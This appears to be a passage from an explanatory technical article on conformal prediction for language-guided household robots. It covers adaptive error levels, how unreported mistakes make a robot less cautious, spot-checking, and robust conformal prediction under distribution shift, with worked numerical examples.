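Once the error level reaches zero or less, the set includes every option and the robot can't miss. A single miss lowers the level by 0.045, so it never falls below −0.045. With the numbers above, the robot can miss at most 0.1 × T + (0.1 + 0.045) ÷ 0.05 times in T decisions, or 0.1 × T + 2.9. That is at most 12 misses in 100 decisions, whatever happens in the home. This helps even the user with the bottom drawer, because after three misses in a row the error level is −0.035 and the robot lists every option for the next instruction.

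This guarantee covers the average over time. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) objects that such an average does not ensure safety at any particular moment. Suppose the robot has brought drinks 30 times without a miss, so its error level has risen from 0.1 to 0.25. With the 19 invented scores, the cutoff is then 0.42, and the robot would no longer ask which of the two bowls to heat, even if the next instruction were the first to involve the microwave.

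### Mistakes that nobody reports

The update requires err_t, which a robot that asks only when uncertain often can't observe. If the robot shows a list, the user picks an option or indicates that none is right, so the robot learns whether the set contained the answer. If the set contains only one option, the robot acts without asking. If it then puts the soda in the wrong drawer while the user is at work, it receives no error signal, and the user may not find the soda for days.

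If the program treats silence as success, unreported mistakes make the robot less cautious. Suppose the robot starts with an error level of 0.1 and acts alone in ten decisions, two of them wrong. The level falls to 0.05 if someone reports both mistakes, but rises to 0.15 if nobody does. At the higher level, the robot acts alone more often, so it has even fewer chances to learn that it was wrong.

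Let r be the share of misses that reach the program. Over a long period, the method keeps the recorded miss rate close to ε, so the true rate is about

ε ÷ r

A target of 10% allows a true miss rate of 20% if half of the misses go unreported, and 40% if three quarters do. Misses can also go unrecorded when the robot does ask, for example when a user who wanted the ceramic bowl settles for the plastic one.

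Leaving the error level unchanged after each solo action doesn't solve the problem, because the program would then learn only from scenarios in which the robot was uncertain. A change of user or model can do the most damage in scenarios where the robot is confident.

An engineer could have the robot ask at random about a small share of the decisions it would otherwise make alone. Suppose it acts alone in 60 of 100 decisions and checks 5% of them, which adds three questions per 100 decisions. If 5% of its solo choices are wrong, the checks will find one mistake in about 670 decisions on average. At ten decisions a day, that takes more than two months. Each mistake found also has to count as about 20, because only one in 20 solo choices is checked. To keep a single one from making the robot ask about everything, γ has to be much smaller, which makes the robot adapt slowly.

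The checks could instead focus on the first days after a known change, such as a software update or a new member of the household, but they could miss changes the engineer isn't told about.

### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Robust conformal prediction needs no error signals after deployment. The engineer chooses a radius r and asks for coverage under every distribution Q that lies within that distance of the calibration distribution P:

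lowest coverage over all Q with distance(P, Q) ≤ r ≥ 1 − ε

Rahaman and colleagues write the resulting threshold as the ordinary threshold plus a safety margin. The margin depends on the radius, on how the engineer measures distance, and usually on the calibration scores.

For the total variation distance, the bound above implies that coverage can fall by at most r, so the engineer calibrates with an error level of ε − r. These are the results for the 19 invented scores and a target of 90%.

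| Radius | Error level for calibration | Threshold | Cutoff | Options in the two-bowl example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 3 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 or less | Infinite | None | All |

Protecting against even a small change makes the prediction sets larger, and the method can't provide useful protection once the radius reaches ε. The translator by Sundarsingh and colleagues had an error level ε of 0.05, and the distance it faced was probably at least 0.15. They suggest robust conformal prediction as a possible remedy for unfamiliar tasks, but with this measure of distance, every prediction set would have to include every possible answer.

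The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which Rahaman and colleagues use, describes the change in more detail. It allows nearly all scores to move a little and a small share to change completely. If every score may move by 0.02 and 5% of them may change in any way, the threshold in the example rises from 0.79 to 0.93 + 0.02 = 0.95. This measure can suit a slightly different model well, because small changes to every score no longer use up the whole error level. But the engineer must still choose both limits, and the guarantee fails if the real change is larger.

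Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the margin small by first moving the calibration data closer to the new conditions. Their work concerns vehicles and other robots that have to avoid moving agents, such as pedestrians. They assume that the changes in behaviour depend on something the robot can observe, such as the density of traffic or the visibility on the road. The method has four steps:

1. A generative model learns how the agents' movements vary with this quantity.
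2. During operation, the robot measures the quantity, and the model generates synthetic movements to match.
3. The program compares these movements with the robot's predictions and uses the errors to calibrate safety regions around the agents.
4. A robust margin enlarges the regions to allow for differences between synthetic and real movements.

The calibration uses the largest normalised prediction error over all agents and moments, much as KnowNo scores a task by its worst step. In a simulator, the method kept its safety guarantee under several kinds of shift, while an earlier planner with fixed calibration data had more safety violations. The researchers also report that the robust margin was needed even when the synthetic data were close to the real data.

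The experiments did not include a language-driven robot. A wider safety region makes a vehicle take a detour, while a lower cutoff makes a kitchen robot ask another question. The approach could carry over where the change depends on a quantity the robot can see, such as the number of bowls on the counter. A language model could write practice instructions for a counter with five bowls instead of two. But the same model would also have to supply the user's intention for each instruction. If it defaults to the top drawer when an instruction doesn't name one, its synthetic users will mean the top drawer too, and the threshold will fit them better than the person in the new home.
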